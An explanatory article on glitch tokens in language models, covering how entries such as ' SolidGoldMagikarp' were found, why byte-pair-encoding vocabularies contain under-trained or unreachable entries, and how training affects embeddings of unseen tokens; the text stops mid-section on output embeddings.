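# Glitch tokens and under-trained vocabulary entries in language models

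## What a glitch token is and how the first ones were found

A glitch token is an entry in a language model's vocabulary that makes the model misbehave when it appears in the input. A user who asks the model to repeat the token may get a different word, an excuse or nonsense, even if the model easily copies ordinary words and random letters. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) gave the first extended description in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, which lists more than a hundred such entries in the vocabulary shared by OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. Researchers now generally attribute the problem to a mismatch between the vocabulary and the training data. Developers usually build the vocabulary before they train the model, and often from other data, so it can contain entries that rarely or never appear in training.

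### From text to token numbers to scores

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer splits it into tokens (words, parts of words, symbols or a few bytes) and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary, so the model receives numbers rather than letters. In an example from *SmartyHeaderCode* (Yedidia, 2023), the GPT-2 tokenizer turns "Hello world!" into 15496 for "Hello", 995 for " world" (including the space) and 0 for "!". Spaces and capitals affect which token is used. *Understanding GPT tokenizers* (Willison, 2023) shows that "The" is token 464, while " the", with a leading space and a lowercase t, is token 262. Common English words usually get a single token, while the Spanish "perro" with a leading space takes two, " per" and "ro".

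Most current models get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding (BPE). BPE starts from very small units and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbours in a body of text into a new token, until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. The tokenizer later applies the same merges to new text. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, point out that BPE usually runs on a smaller dataset than the model's own training data, and that the shorter pieces stay in the vocabulary after a merge. In GPT-2, for example, "Nitrome" is token 42066, " TheNitrome" is 42089 and " TheNitromeFan" is 42090, numbered in the order they were merged. BPE adds strings that are frequent in the text used to build the vocabulary, without checking whether they are also frequent in the text used to train the model.

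The string " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username with a space in front, is a single token in the GPT-2 vocabulary, number 43453. The model uses that number to look up a row in a table called the input embedding matrix, which has one row for each of the 50,257 tokens. The row is the token's input embedding, a list of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 model. The model receives this list instead of the token's letters, so it can learn how the token is spelled only through training.

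The model's layers then combine the row with the rows of the surrounding tokens and arrive at a vector *h* for the position where the next token should go. Each token *i* in the vocabulary also has an output embedding *e*, and the model scores the token by multiplying the two vectors together:

$$z_i = e_i \cdot h, \qquad p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The second formula turns the scores into probabilities. *T* is the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is. At temperature 0 the program takes the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should always give the same output.

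To repeat a token as a single unit, a model needs an input embedding from which its layers can identify the token, and an output embedding that lets the token score higher than the other 50,256. GPT-2 uses one matrix for both, a design called tied embeddings. GPT-J, an independent model that uses GPT-2's tokenizer, has a separate matrix for each.

### An accident of clustering

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins discovered faulty tokens by accident. In January 2023, at the AI safety research programme SERI-MATS, they were developing a way to search for the prompt that makes a chosen output most probable. The search moves through embedding space in small steps and relies on related tokens lying close together. To examine how tokens were grouped, they used k-means clustering, an algorithm that sorts points into groups around a centre, and found many groups that made sense.

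They then looked up the token nearest to each centre, which should have been a typical member of its group. The same few strings kept appearing over many runs, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan", "cloneembedreportprint" and some control characters. These tokens usually did not belong to the group whose centre they were nearest to.

Rumbelow and Watkins first guessed, wrongly, that the strings had the shortest vectors and so lay closest to the origin. They then guessed that many of them lay near the centre of all the token vectors. This was true in the smallest GPT-2 model and in GPT-J, where " SolidGoldMagikarp" is 0.063 from the centre, compared with 1.003 for the average token. But *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) reports that in GPT2-xl, the largest GPT-2 model, the odd tokens tended to be as far from the centre as possible, at distances of around 3.3 against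 an average of 1.84. Nearness to the centre was therefore a useful clue, but it would have been a poor way to define glitch tokens.

Web searches for the strings turned up little at first. Watkins and Rumbelow then asked ChatGPT about them and found that it could not even repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", returning "distribute" instead. In *SolidGoldMagikarp III* (2023), they later traced many of the strings to online shops, game logs and a Reddit forum where people count upwards together.

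On 2 February 2023, three days before their post, a Twitter exchange archived as *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023) included a dare to get GPT-3 to repeat the string. One participant reported that ChatGPT and the GPT-3.5 model text-davinci-003 very reliably answered "distribute", while text-davinci-002 answered "disperse". The wrong answers were consistent enough to identify a model. Within days, janus and jdp (2023) used them in *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* to match several of OpenAI's instruction-following models to their base models.

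### What the models returned

ChatGPT offered no temperature setting and was changing from day to day, so Rumbelow and Watkins moved most of their tests to davinci-instruct-beta, a GPT-3 model tuned to follow instructions. They set the temperature to 0 and wrote twelve versions of a request for the model to repeat a given string.

Sometimes the model substituted another word, such as "distribute", or evaded the request with a reply like "I can't hear you". It answered "StreamerBot" with an insult, "You're a jerk." Sometimes it tried to spell the string and got it wrong, giving "N-E-S-T-A-R-D" for "oreAndOnline". Some prompts also gave different outputs on different runs, which should not happen at temperature 0. For " guiActiveUn", the model returned "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that rounding errors caused this, but did not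 test the idea. If several candidate tokens have almost the same score, a tiny error can change which one scores highest.

These examples are selected, and the insults and ominous one-liners got more attention than they deserve as evidence. Rumbelow and Watkins's follow-up includes a small comparison that is more informative. They gave three open models a prompt with three correctly copied strings, followed by a fourth string to copy. They tested 85 of the odd tokens, 100 random English words and 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits.

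| Model | Odd tokens copied | English words copied | Nonsense strings copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 18 of 85 (21%) | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| GPT2-xl | 43 of 85 (51%) | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| GPT-J | 17 of 85 (20%) | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

GPT-J copied every random string in the nonsense column, even though those strings were also new to it, so unfamiliar text can't fully explain the failures. The tokenizer breaks a random string into short pieces that the model has seen many times, whereas " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a single token. The test used only one prompt format, so the exact percentages are a rough guide, but the gap is very large. It also appears in models without any instruction tuning, so the failures were not a product of ChatGPT's politeness training.

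A detail from the discussion under the same post also suggests that the failures depend on the token rather than the spelling. In GPT-2's vocabulary, "rawdownload" is a single token, number 30905, but with a space in front, the same letters become two ordinary tokens, " raw" and "download". ChatGPT failed on the string inside quotation marks, where no space precedes it, but repeated it correctly without them.

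### The February patch and " davidjl"

On 14 February 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins added a note to their post saying that OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT. They inferred this from a change in its outputs, since it could now repeat the strings that it had previously been unable to repeat. The GPT-3 models in OpenAI's Playground, a web page for experimenting with prompts, still failed.

By April there was a good explanation for why newer models could handle " SolidGoldMagikarp". Yedidia noted that GPT-4 and the default GPT-3.5 model on the ChatGPT website used a new tokenizer with a vocabulary of about 100,000 entries, twice the old size. The new vocabulary no longer included the " SolidGoldMagikarp" token, so the models could handle the string without being trained on that token. The tokenizer instead splits it into " Solid", "Gold", "Mag", "ik" and "arp", which are all common. A switch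 of tokenizer would also explain the February change, though that is only an inference.

The new vocabulary also had glitch tokens. Yedidia searched the 2,000 tokens from 98,000 to 99,999, excluding those with punctuation or non-Roman letters, and found three that the models could hardly repeat or could not repeat at all: "SmartyHeaderCode", "APolynomial" and " davidjl". The last had also been a glitch token in the old vocabulary. It probably comes from the username of davidjl123, another keen member of the counting forum. Willison wrote in June 2023 that davidjl123 had posted there 163,477 times.

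Riley Goodside (2023) made this token well known on 8 June 2023 with four prompts to GPT-4. Willison transcribed the results. When Goodside asked for the string back, GPT-4 returned "jndl". When he asked how many letters the username had, it counted four, in "jdnl". A request to compare "jdl" with " davidjl" produced a comparison of "jdl" with "jspb", and an open question about the name led to a reply about the abbreviation "JDL". (Willison gives the token's number as 23282, but that is its place in GPT-2's vocabulary. In GPT-4's it falls in the range that Yedidia searched.)

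Goodside also observed that the failure disappeared without the leading space, and that GPT-4 could write the name if the prompt supplied it in two or more pieces to join. He concluded that the model could write the string but not read it. That seems right for the letters, and it places at least part of the fault on the input side. But GPT-4 could have written the joined name using other tokens, so the result doesn't show whether it could produce the single token " davidjl".

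OpenAI shut down every GPT-3 model on 4 January 2024, as Watkins (2024) records in *′ petertodd’’s last stand*, so nobody outside the company can rerun the original davinci-instruct-beta prompts. Tests on GPT-2 and GPT-J can still be repeated because their weights are public.

### Four terms and three test cases

At first, these tokens had no fixed name. Watkins and Rumbelow mostly called them "weird tokens" and collected the terms "glitch", "aberrant", "forbidden", "unspeakable" and "cursed" from other people's discussions. To compile a full list, they gave all 50,257 tokens to davinci-instruct-beta and discarded those it returned intact, ignoring differences in capitals and hyphens. A few thousand remained. They passed these to ChatGPT in lists of 50, which left 374, under 1% of the vocabulary. They judged about 133 of these "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused", by a criterion they called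 fuzzy.

Later work distinguished glitch tokens' odd behavior from its cause. Land and Bartolo, two researchers at the AI company Cohere, use "under-trained" for tokens that appeared so rarely in the training data that the model learned little about them. They reserve "untrained" for tokens with a clear indication that they never appeared there at all. Both terms depend on how a particular model was trained, so a token can be under-trained in one model but not in another with the same vocabulary.

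An unreachable token is one that the tokenizer never produces from ordinary text. To find these tokens, Land and Bartolo convert a token's number into its string, tokenize the string again and check whether they get the same number. This check requires only the tokenizer. An unreachable token may still have been trained. In the tokenizer of OLMo, an open research model, they found over 200 unreachable combinations of spaces and line breaks, many of which had apparently occurred in training.

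"Glitch token" is best defined by behaviour. *Glitch Tokens*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong by Raemon and CronoDAS (2023), defines glitch tokens as those "that cause anomalous output". Land and Bartolo use the term for tokens nearly or entirely absent from training, which makes the explanation part of the definition. The behavioural definition leaves the cause open for each token, but the label means little until one knows which test the token failed.

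Typing " SolidGoldMagikarp" with its leading space produces token 43453 in GPT-2's tokenizer, so the token is reachable. Whether it is a glitch token depends on the model. Land and Bartolo wrote repetitive prompts that push a normal token's probability high, and counted a glitch token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1% on all of them. The token meets this criterion in GPT-J and in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model that also reused GPT-2's tokenizer. It is not among the confirmed tokens in the GPT-2 models they tested, probably because GPT-2's training data was closer to the data used to build the tokenizer. These results support calling the token "under-trained" in GPT-J and Phi-2, but calling it "untrained" would require evidence from the training data. GPT-4's tokenizer no longer has a single entry for the string, so the question does not apply there.

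Reserved placeholders are normally untrained by design. GPT-J's vocabulary, for example, has 143 dummy entries, which its developers added only to bring the total to 50,400, a number that divides more conveniently. Land and Bartolo use such entries as a reference for what an untrained embedding looks like, but they found that some placeholders which should never have occurred in training apparently had, most likely because programming guides and code repositories mention them by name. Many systems block these names in user input, so even a completely untrained placeholder may be unreachable and never cause a fault. If the tokenizer accepts its name as plain text, however, the placeholder can fail a repetition test just as " SolidGoldMagikarp" does. Rumbelow and Watkins removed the dummies from their GPT-J lists before looking at what was left.

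Word endings such as "ortunately" are the hardest case. The "merely confused" tokens were often word endings. For example, ChatGPT returned "website" for "bsite", "physics" for "ysics" and "sovereignty" for "ignty". It could easily produce the requested letters as part of the longer word but had great difficulty producing them alone. Watkins remarked at the time that the failure to repeat these "headless" tokens seemed separate from the failure on true glitch tokens like " SolidGoldMagikarp". He was then measuring how often a model reproduced each token over many prompts, and that kind of score doesn't distinguish between the two.

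Yedidia's explanation for the endings is plausible. A token like "innitus" probably almost always followed a "t" in training, so a prompt that presents it alone is very unlike the training data. On this account, the model makes the error because it has learned a strong tendency to supply the whole word, not because it has learned nothing about the token. The tendency was weaker in the better model, GPT-4, which almost always repeated such endings perfectly, while GPT-3.5 occasionally failed to. "Ortunately" is therefore a glitch token if the test is exact repetition in isolation, but not if the test is whether the output is unrelated to the string.

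A token's appearance doesn't show whether it is under-trained, though. Land and Bartolo confirmed "FFIRMED", evidently the tail of "AFFIRMED", as under-trained in GPT-NeoX, Pythia and OLMo, which use the same or nearly the same tokenizer. Some word endings are common in the training data and are only out of place when they stand alone, while others hardly appear in it. Telling them apart requires evidence about the training data or the weights, as well as the model's answer.

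## Why a token can be in the vocabulary but missing from training

A string enters a BPE vocabulary because it is frequent in the text developers use to build the tokenizer. The model learns about that token only if it also appears in the training text, which is often a different collection and may have been cleaned with different software. At least six things can cause a token to be missing from the training text, and more than one can affect the same token.

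### The tokenizer and the model see different text

The best-known entries that result from a mismatch between the tokenizer's text and the model's training text are in GPT-2's vocabulary. Several are the usernames of prolific posters in the Reddit counting forum, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan", " davidjl", Adinida and Smartstocks. A frequency count treats a username that appears above tens of thousands of very short posts like any other common word.

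Other GPT-2 entries are field names from the source code of online shops, such as "quickShipAvailable", "isSpecialOrderable", "inventoryQuantity" and "BuyableInstoreAndOnline". The shop's software uses them to store information about a product, and customers never see them. A pipeline that keeps only the visible text of a web page would delete them, which may be why they rarely appeared in the training data. The text used to build GPT-2's vocabulary is not public, so this is an inference from the strings.

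Ten more entries come from files of the space-flight game Kerbal Space Program, and " petertodd" and " gmaxwell" match the usernames of two Bitcoin developers. Another group comes from the Japanese mobile game Puzzle & Dragons. It apparently includes three nested pieces of サーティワン ("thirty-one"), which came from an in-game promotion for the ice-cream chain Baskin-Robbins.

Entries with this cause tend to occur in related groups. For example, GPT-2's vocabulary has more than a dozen field names that seem to belong to the same shop software. Related entries often have token numbers close together because their strings were about equally frequent.

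### Chinese spam in the GPT-4o vocabulary

In May 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o with a new vocabulary of about 200,000 entries, which covered languages other than English much better than the old one. According to the AI Incident Database, Tianle Cai, a PhD student at Princeton, noticed that most of the longest Chinese entries came from spam and pornography sites. Zeyi Yang reported in *MIT Technology Review* that more than 90 of the 100 longest did. These entries included phrases about lotteries, betting on car races and free adult videos.

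Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem* (2024), which reprinted parts of Yang's article, took this to mean that such phrases made up 90% of the language used to train the model. As one commenter pointed out, that doesn't follow, because the text used to build the tokenizer is not the text used to train the model. The longest entries are also a poor sample of either text. Most Chinese words are one or two characters long, so a long entry requires a phrase that recurs word for word. Another commenter observed that spammers repeat themselves a lot and in longer phrases.

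A fuller count comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*. They recruited six experts, from fields including Chinese linguistics and computer science, to label every Chinese entry of more than two characters. The experts judged 773 of them, or 46.6%, to be polluted. Of these, 459 concerned online gambling and 219 were adult content. The rest advertised video sites and unofficial game servers or were oddities such as "leave something for the master". Gambling and adult phrases alone make up about 41% of the long entries. (The abstract of Zhang and colleagues' conference version gives 23%, but the table in the same version has the counts above.)

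Other developers' vocabularies contain far fewer polluted entries. The Qwen models from Alibaba have 48, or 1%, and DeepSeek-V3 has 17, or 0.17%. Zhang and colleagues labelled these with a fine-tuned language model instead of experts, so small differences mean little, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain a gap between 47% and 1%. They found no polluted entries in GPT-4's vocabulary and suggest that its text may have been clean. The evidence for that is weaker than it seems, because GPT-4's vocabulary has at most about 104 long Chinese entries. That is the number their percentages imply for Llama 3's vocabulary, which contains GPT-4's.

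Zhang and colleagues also tried to work backwards from the vocabulary to the text. BPE adds entries roughly in order of frequency, so an entry's number gives a clue to how often the string occurred. They built tokenizers on public datasets and fitted a curve for the frequency *F* of the entry with number *i*:

$$F(t_i) = e^{\beta_1}\, i^{\,\beta_2}$$

They then applied the curve to entry 185,946, the Chinese name of a Japanese adult-film actress, and estimated that pages related to her made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data. As a check, they mixed such pages into the Pile, a large public dataset, at that rate and ran BPE on the result. The name came out as entry 181,497, close to its actual position of 185,946.

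This is good evidence about the tokenizer's training text, but Zhang and colleagues wrongly describe it as evidence about the model's training text. They also report that the name appears about 2.6 times more often than 您好, a polite "hello", which is entry 188,633. But the two entry numbers are so close that the curve gives both strings almost the same frequency. The factor of 2.6 seems to arise because the formula for a string's share of the text also multiplies by the string's length, and the name has five characters while the greeting has two.

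It is unclear how much of the spam reached the model. Zhang and colleagues suppose that it was in the pre-training text, the web pages a model first learns from, but not in the later stages of training. They cite a news page in the public dataset mC4 where a gambling phrase from the vocabulary appears 67 times, with the spam at the top and bottom of otherwise normal text. Such spam could get past a filter that assesses each page as a whole, but this is only one page, from a dataset that OpenAI may not have used.

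The other possibility is that OpenAI built the vocabulary before filtering the spam out of the training data. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models with public weights and an extended version of the same vocabulary. It states that their pre-training data was filtered for harmful content, especially dangerous biological knowledge, but doesn't mention gambling or adult spam. Tests of GPT-5, which also inherited the entries, suggest that some of the phrases occurred in its training data and others probably did not.

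An objectionable vocabulary entry is not necessarily under-trained. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) reports groups of ethically concerning words in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. These words lie along some of the strongest directions in the model's output matrix, which suggests they appeared often in training.

### Reused and extended vocabularies

Many developers reuse an existing tokenizer instead of building their own, so the text used to build the tokenizer may have little in common with the text used to train the model. Land and Bartolo's counts allow comparisons between models that share a vocabulary. For each model, they took roughly the 2% of entries that looked most under-trained based on the weights and counted those that the model almost never produced when prompted.

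| Model | Source of the vocabulary | Entries | Confirmed of those tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Its own | 50,257 | 67 of 999 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | 50,400 | 200 of 999 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2 | 50,295 | 103 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Its own, built on the model's training data | 50,277 | 10 of 993 |
| Pythia 6.7B | GPT-NeoX | 50,277 | 14 of 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 50,280 | 178 of 993 |
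| Llama 3 8B | GPT-4, extended | 128,256 | 556 of 2,540 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | GPT-4, extended | 151,646 | 2,450 of 2,966 |

GPT-J and GPT-NeoX have vocabularies of almost the same size, but GPT-J has twenty times as many confirmed under-trained entries. The GPT-NeoX developers built their tokenizer and trained their model on the same dataset, the Pile, whereas GPT-J uses a tokenizer that another organisation built on other text. OLMo uses the GPT-NeoX tokenizer but was trained on different data, and it has 178 confirmed under-trained entries, many more than GPT-NeoX.

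These counts also depend on the model. Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B, two sizes of the same Google model with the same vocabulary, have 3,161 and 800 confirmed entries. A threefold gap, such as the one between GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, could therefore have causes other than the data. Pythia 6.7B and OLMo 7B are probably the best pair to compare, because they are nearly the same size and use nearly the same vocabulary. Their counts differ by a factor of almost thirteen.

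Developers who extend an existing vocabulary can inherit its unused entries and add more of their own. Llama 3 and Qwen started from GPT-4's vocabulary of about 100,000 entries and inherited strings such as " ForCanBeConverted", which also fails in StableLM2, another model with that vocabulary. When the same odd string fails in unrelated models, a shared tokenizer is the likely reason. Meta added 28,000 entries for Llama 3, including "krvldkf". Alibaba added about 50,000 for Qwen, including archaic Chinese characters and Korean syllables that can be written but don't occur in normal text.

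Qwen's result is probably an undercount, because the 32B model failed on 83% of the entries tested and would likely fail on some of those that Land and Bartolo left out. Llama 3 8B failed on 22% of the entries tested.

Extending a vocabulary can also add relatively few under-trained entries. Rakuten 7B is a Japanese model derived from Mistral 7B. Its developers enlarged the vocabulary from 32,000 to 48,000 entries and then continued pre-training. It has 66 confirmed under-trained entries against 53 for Mistral 7B, an increase of about 25% for a vocabulary that is 50% larger.

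### One document can be enough

BPE counts how often a pair of adjacent tokens occurs, regardless of how many documents contain it, so a single file that repeats a string thousands of times can add that string to the vocabulary.

Outsiders can rarely confirm that this has happened, because most companies keep the tokenizer's data private. But the BigCode project published the data for StarCoder2, its family of models for writing computer code, and Land and Bartolo searched it for the sources of under-trained entries. Several long entries made of run-together placeholder Latin came from one document that demonstrates how long a variable name can be in Java. The entry "BjKPZFq" came from one document full of encoded data. "Ostschwizertütsch", a name for eastern Swiss German, came from a file of solutions to a Wordle game that sorts words by dialect.

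Such strings are under-trained even if the model's data includes the same file. Suppose the tokenizer's text is a random 1% of the model's text. A word that occurs 5,000 times in the sample, spread over many documents, will occur about 500,000 times in the full collection. A string that occurs 5,000 times in one file will still occur only 5,000 times, always in the same surroundings. BPE ranks the two equally, but the model trains on the word a hundred times as often. If a later cleaning step removes the file as junk, the model never trains on the string.

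GPT-2's vocabulary also has a token for a long run of the characters "ÃÂ", the kind of garble that results from reading text with the wrong character encoding. BPE merges the two characters, then joins pairs of the result, and so on until a single token covers 64 characters. That token occurs 9,468 times in OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data, and every instance comes from archive.org. One page alone has about 200,000 characters of the garble. This token is not rare by raw count, so it helps to also check how many separate sources contain a string.

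### Fragments left behind by merging

BPE keeps shorter pieces in the vocabulary after merging them into a longer token. A piece that occurs almost only inside that longer token will then almost never appear as a separate token in the training data. Land and Bartolo call these pieces intermediate fragments.

GPT-2's entry " practition" is a clear example. It is number 17629, while " practitioners" is 24068 and " practitioner" is 32110, so BPE made the fragment first and the two words later. Suppose that the string occurs 10,000 times in the tokenizer's text (the figures are invented, but the order of the merges is real):

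| Stage | " practition" | " practitioners" | " practitioner" |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPE creates the fragment | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| It merges the fragment with "ers" | 4,000 | 6,000 | 0 |
| It merges the fragment with "er" | 10 | 6,000 | 3,990 |

The fragment needed a high count to get its number, but that count is out of date as soon as the later merges happen. What matters for training is the remainder:

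$$n_{\text{left}} = n_{\text{created}} - \sum_k m_k = 10{,}000 - (6{,}000 + 3{,}990) = 10$$

Here *m* is the number of occurrences that each later merge absorbs. When the tokenizer processes the model's training text, it applies the same merges in the same order, so the word "practitioners" always becomes token 24068 and 17629 never appears there. If the training text has the same proportions, the fragment appears as a separate token once for every 999 times that one of the two words appears.

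A search of OpenWebText found only 13 uses of " practition" as a separate token, and most were misspellings such as "practitioneer" or words broken at the end of a line.

Fragments are fairly easy to recognise because the whole string sits inside a longer entry. Llama 2 has " gepublic", a piece of the Dutch " gepubliceerd" ("published"), and Rakuten 7B has 稲田大学, the name of Waseda University without its first character. Close token IDs can be another hint. " TheNitrome" and " TheNitromeFan" are neighbours in GPT-2's vocabulary because the second string was almost as frequent as the first, so BPE merged it immediately afterwards. But " practition" comes more than 6,000 places before " practitioners". Some fragments also cause no trouble. In informal tests on GPT-2, " volunte" behaved normally, presumably because it appeared often enough in training.

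The same process can leave vocabulary entries for incomplete characters. Computers store text as bytes, and many characters outside English take two to four bytes. If BPE works on bytes, it may join the first two bytes of a three-byte character and only later add the third, and the two-byte piece stays in the vocabulary.

Matching the tokenizer's data more closely to the model's training data wouldn't remove all of these fragments. *MUTANT* (2025) compares two tokenizers for Indian languages, both built from the same corpus. The first 90% of their vocabularies is identical. For the last 10%, one tokenizer continues with ordinary BPE, while the other starts to add entries that span several words. The researchers trained a small model with each tokenizer and looked for embeddings that resembled those of dummy entries that never occurred in training. The model with ordinary BPE had far more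 of them, and a difference in source text can't explain this because the tokenizers shared a corpus. The researchers didn't confirm the candidates by prompting.

### Different cleaning at different stages

Sometimes the tokenizer and the model are trained on the same text, but different software prepares it for each. A small difference in format can then keep a whole class of tokens out of the model's training data.

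The carriage return, an invisible character, is one example. Text files from Windows usually end each line with a carriage return and a newline, while files from other systems use the newline alone. If the tokenizer's training text keeps the carriage returns, BPE can merge them with the punctuation before them. If a later step deletes them from the model's training text, none of the merged tokens can occur there. Most of the under-trained entries that Land and Bartolo found in Mistral's models are strings of punctuation that end in a carriage return. In GPT-2, all the basic control characters except the newline appear to be untrained, including the tab. Users can still paste such characters into a prompt, so the model may receive input that its developers removed from training.

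The Yi models, from the Chinese company 01.AI, have entries such as "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly". Programmers write a newline as a backslash followed by "n", and some processing step seems to have dropped the backslash and left the "n" attached to the next word. In Cohere's Command R models, Land and Bartolo found odd tokens for the English flag followed by invisible characters. They traced these to an open-source program that reads Wikipedia pages and converted pictures of flags into emojis.

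The rules for splitting text before BPE starts can also cause a mismatch. GPT-4's tokenizer allows a token to begin with a single punctuation mark, so "$PostalCodesNL" can be one entry, but the tokenizer splits the string differently when a space comes before it. StableLM2's developers reused GPT-4's vocabulary but split numbers into single digits, which left the entries for longer numbers unused. A change in a widely used tokenizer library partly caused the unreachable combinations of spaces and line breaks in OLMo's tokenizer.

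### Entries that ordinary text never uses

Some entries would stay untrained even with perfectly matched data, because developers put them in the vocabulary without counting anything.

Many tokenizers include all 256 possible bytes so that they can represent any text. But UTF-8, the standard way to store text as bytes, uses only 243 of them. The values 192 and 193 would start two-byte versions of characters that fit into one byte, and the values from 245 to 255 would start characters longer than four bytes or other invalid sequences. Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral also have byte entries for ordinary letters and digits that already have their own tokens, so their tokenizers never use the byte entries.

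A tokenizer that leaves bytes out of its vocabulary can mishandle input that contains them. StarCoder2's tokenizer, for example, lacks the byte 241, which no currently defined character needs but which can still occur in input. When it does, the tokenizer replaces the byte with the end-of-document token.

Reserved placeholders are usually untrained on purpose. They let developers add functions later without changing the tokenizer. A model can have many of them. Land and Bartolo counted 1,542 untrained special tokens in AI21's Jamba model.

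Entries that developers add by hand for ordinary use are more likely to be mistakes. Command R has more than 1,400 such entries for emojis, all of them unreachable and clearly untrained. They are untrained because the tokenizer represents emojis with other tokens, not because emojis are rare. The Yi tokenizer has three unreachable entries for Chinese phrases that include Mao Zedong's name. Developers can find unreachable entries like these from the tokenizer alone.

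### Carelessness or purpose?

Some rare entries, such as placeholders and spare bytes, have a clear purpose. The tokenizer also needs fragments such as " practition" as a step in building " practitioners", although the model has no use for them. People who study these entries disagree about whether junk such as usernames, garbled text and spam serves some purpose or is there through carelessness.

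Those who blame carelessness argue that OpenAI built its vocabulary from text it had not yet cleaned, and that nobody checked the result. The Chinese entries support this, since any reader of Chinese would have noticed them in a list of the longest tokens, and other companies' vocabularies have very few such entries. Some people also argue that GPT-4o did not train on so much spam, because more of it would have surfaced in attacks that make OpenAI's models print memorised training text. But the best-known attack of this kind appeared in November 2023, six months before GPT-4o, when OpenAI's models still used the older vocabulary.

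The opposing view is that junk entries help a model learn from messy web pages. If a gambling slogan is a single token, the model can learn to ignore it and still use the rest of the page, and the slogan doesn't affect the embeddings of the ordinary characters it contains. This might help with pages like the mC4 news page, which has spam at the top and bottom. A Language Log reader similarly saw the single-token phrases as partly successful in limiting the influence of spam.

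There is little direct evidence for this benefit. In one informal trial, someone inserted a garbled token into the sentence "Paris is the capital of" and had GPT-2 continue it. One continuation discussed France and another an Arab country, but the continuations without the token were also erratic. Even if a model does learn to ignore such tokens, that wouldn't show that anyone planned it or that the model is better for it. A proper test would compare two models trained on the same text, one with the junk entries and one without, but neither side offers one.

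The entries may survive because they use so few parameters. The figures in OpenAI's model card imply that each entry takes up 5,760 of the larger gpt-oss model's parameters, 2,880 for reading the token and 2,880 for writing it. The 773 polluted Chinese entries would therefore use about 4.5 million of the model's 117 billion parameters, or roughly 0.004%. A developer who noticed them might reasonably have decided that building a new vocabulary wasn't worth the trouble.

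On the present evidence, carelessness better explains most of the junk. When Land and Bartolo reported faults, several developers treated them as bugs. Google's Gemma team released a fix for its unreachable web-page tags, and the maintainers of the Wikipedia program accepted a correction for the flags.

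## What training does to a token it never sees

Even if a token never occurs in the training text, training changes its input and output embeddings, each for different reasons. A short calculation shows roughly where each embedding ends up, and the results suggest several explanations for the odd behaviour of glitch tokens.

### The input side

Developers usually start both matrices with small random numbers. For each batch of text, the training program measures how badly the model predicts each next token (the loss) and calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. It then moves each parameter a short way in the direction that reduces the loss. A token's input embedding affects the loss only if the token occurs in the batch, so if the token never occurs, the gradient for that embedding is exactly zero at every step.

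The vector can still shrink through weight decay. In AdamW, the training algorithm that the OLMo developers used for all their runs according to *OLMo* (2024), each step multiplies the parameter by a number just below 1, whatever the gradient is. If *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, and *λ* is the strength of the decay, then an unseen token's input embedding *v* after *T* steps is

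$$v_T = (1-\eta\lambda)^T\, v_0$$

With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, each step removes 0.003% of the vector's length. After 100,000 steps, the remaining share is

$$(1-0.00003)^{100{,}000} \approx e^{-3} \approx 0.05$$

About 5% of the original length is left, and the vector still points in its initial random direction. Most developers lower the learning rate during a run. If it falls linearly to zero, the exponent halves and about 22% of the length is left.

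Many training runs are much longer than the one in the example. OLMo 7B trained on 2.46 trillion tokens in batches of about 4 million, or about 615,000 steps. Over that many steps, the example's learning rate and weight decay would shrink an unseen token's vector to about a hundred-millionth of its original length, or a ten-thousandth if the learning rate fell evenly to zero.

Decay also shrinks the vectors of rare tokens. At the constant rate in the example, a token that occurs once every 100,000 steps loses 95% of its vector's length between occurrences, so updates to the vector have little chance to accumulate.

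All this assumes that developers apply weight decay to embeddings, which not all do. The first version of OLMo did not, so an unseen token kept its random starting vector. OLMo v1.7 does, and Land and Bartolo found that the input embeddings of its untrained tokens have lengths near zero. Marin, an open project that trained an 8-billion-parameter model with Llama 3's tokenizer, exempts input embeddings from decay like the first OLMo, so any Llama 3 token missing from Marin's data should still have its starting vector.

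GPT-NeoX and Pythia apply weight decay only to the weights used for the current batch. An unseen token therefore keeps its starting vector, while a rare token's vector shrinks only on the steps that also train it. In these models, Land and Bartolo found that the under-trained vectors were short but not close to zero. They think this approach probably makes the problem less severe, but they know of no systematic comparison in recent language models.

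The distances that Rumbelow and Watkins measured in GPT-J fit this account. The vectors for " attRot", "EStreamFrame" and "PsyNetMessage" are 0.0618, 0.0626 and 0.0629 from the centre of all the token vectors, almost the same distance as " SolidGoldMagikarp". Random vectors with thousands of numbers have almost the same length, so if they shrink by the same factor, they should end up almost equally far from the centre.

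### The output side

An output embedding gets a gradient from every position in the training text, because the model scores the whole vocabulary each time it predicts a token. If *h* is the hidden state (the vector that the layers produce for that position) and *p* is the probability the model gives to token *i*, the gradient of the loss with respect to the token's output embedding is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_i} = (p_i - y_i)\,h$$

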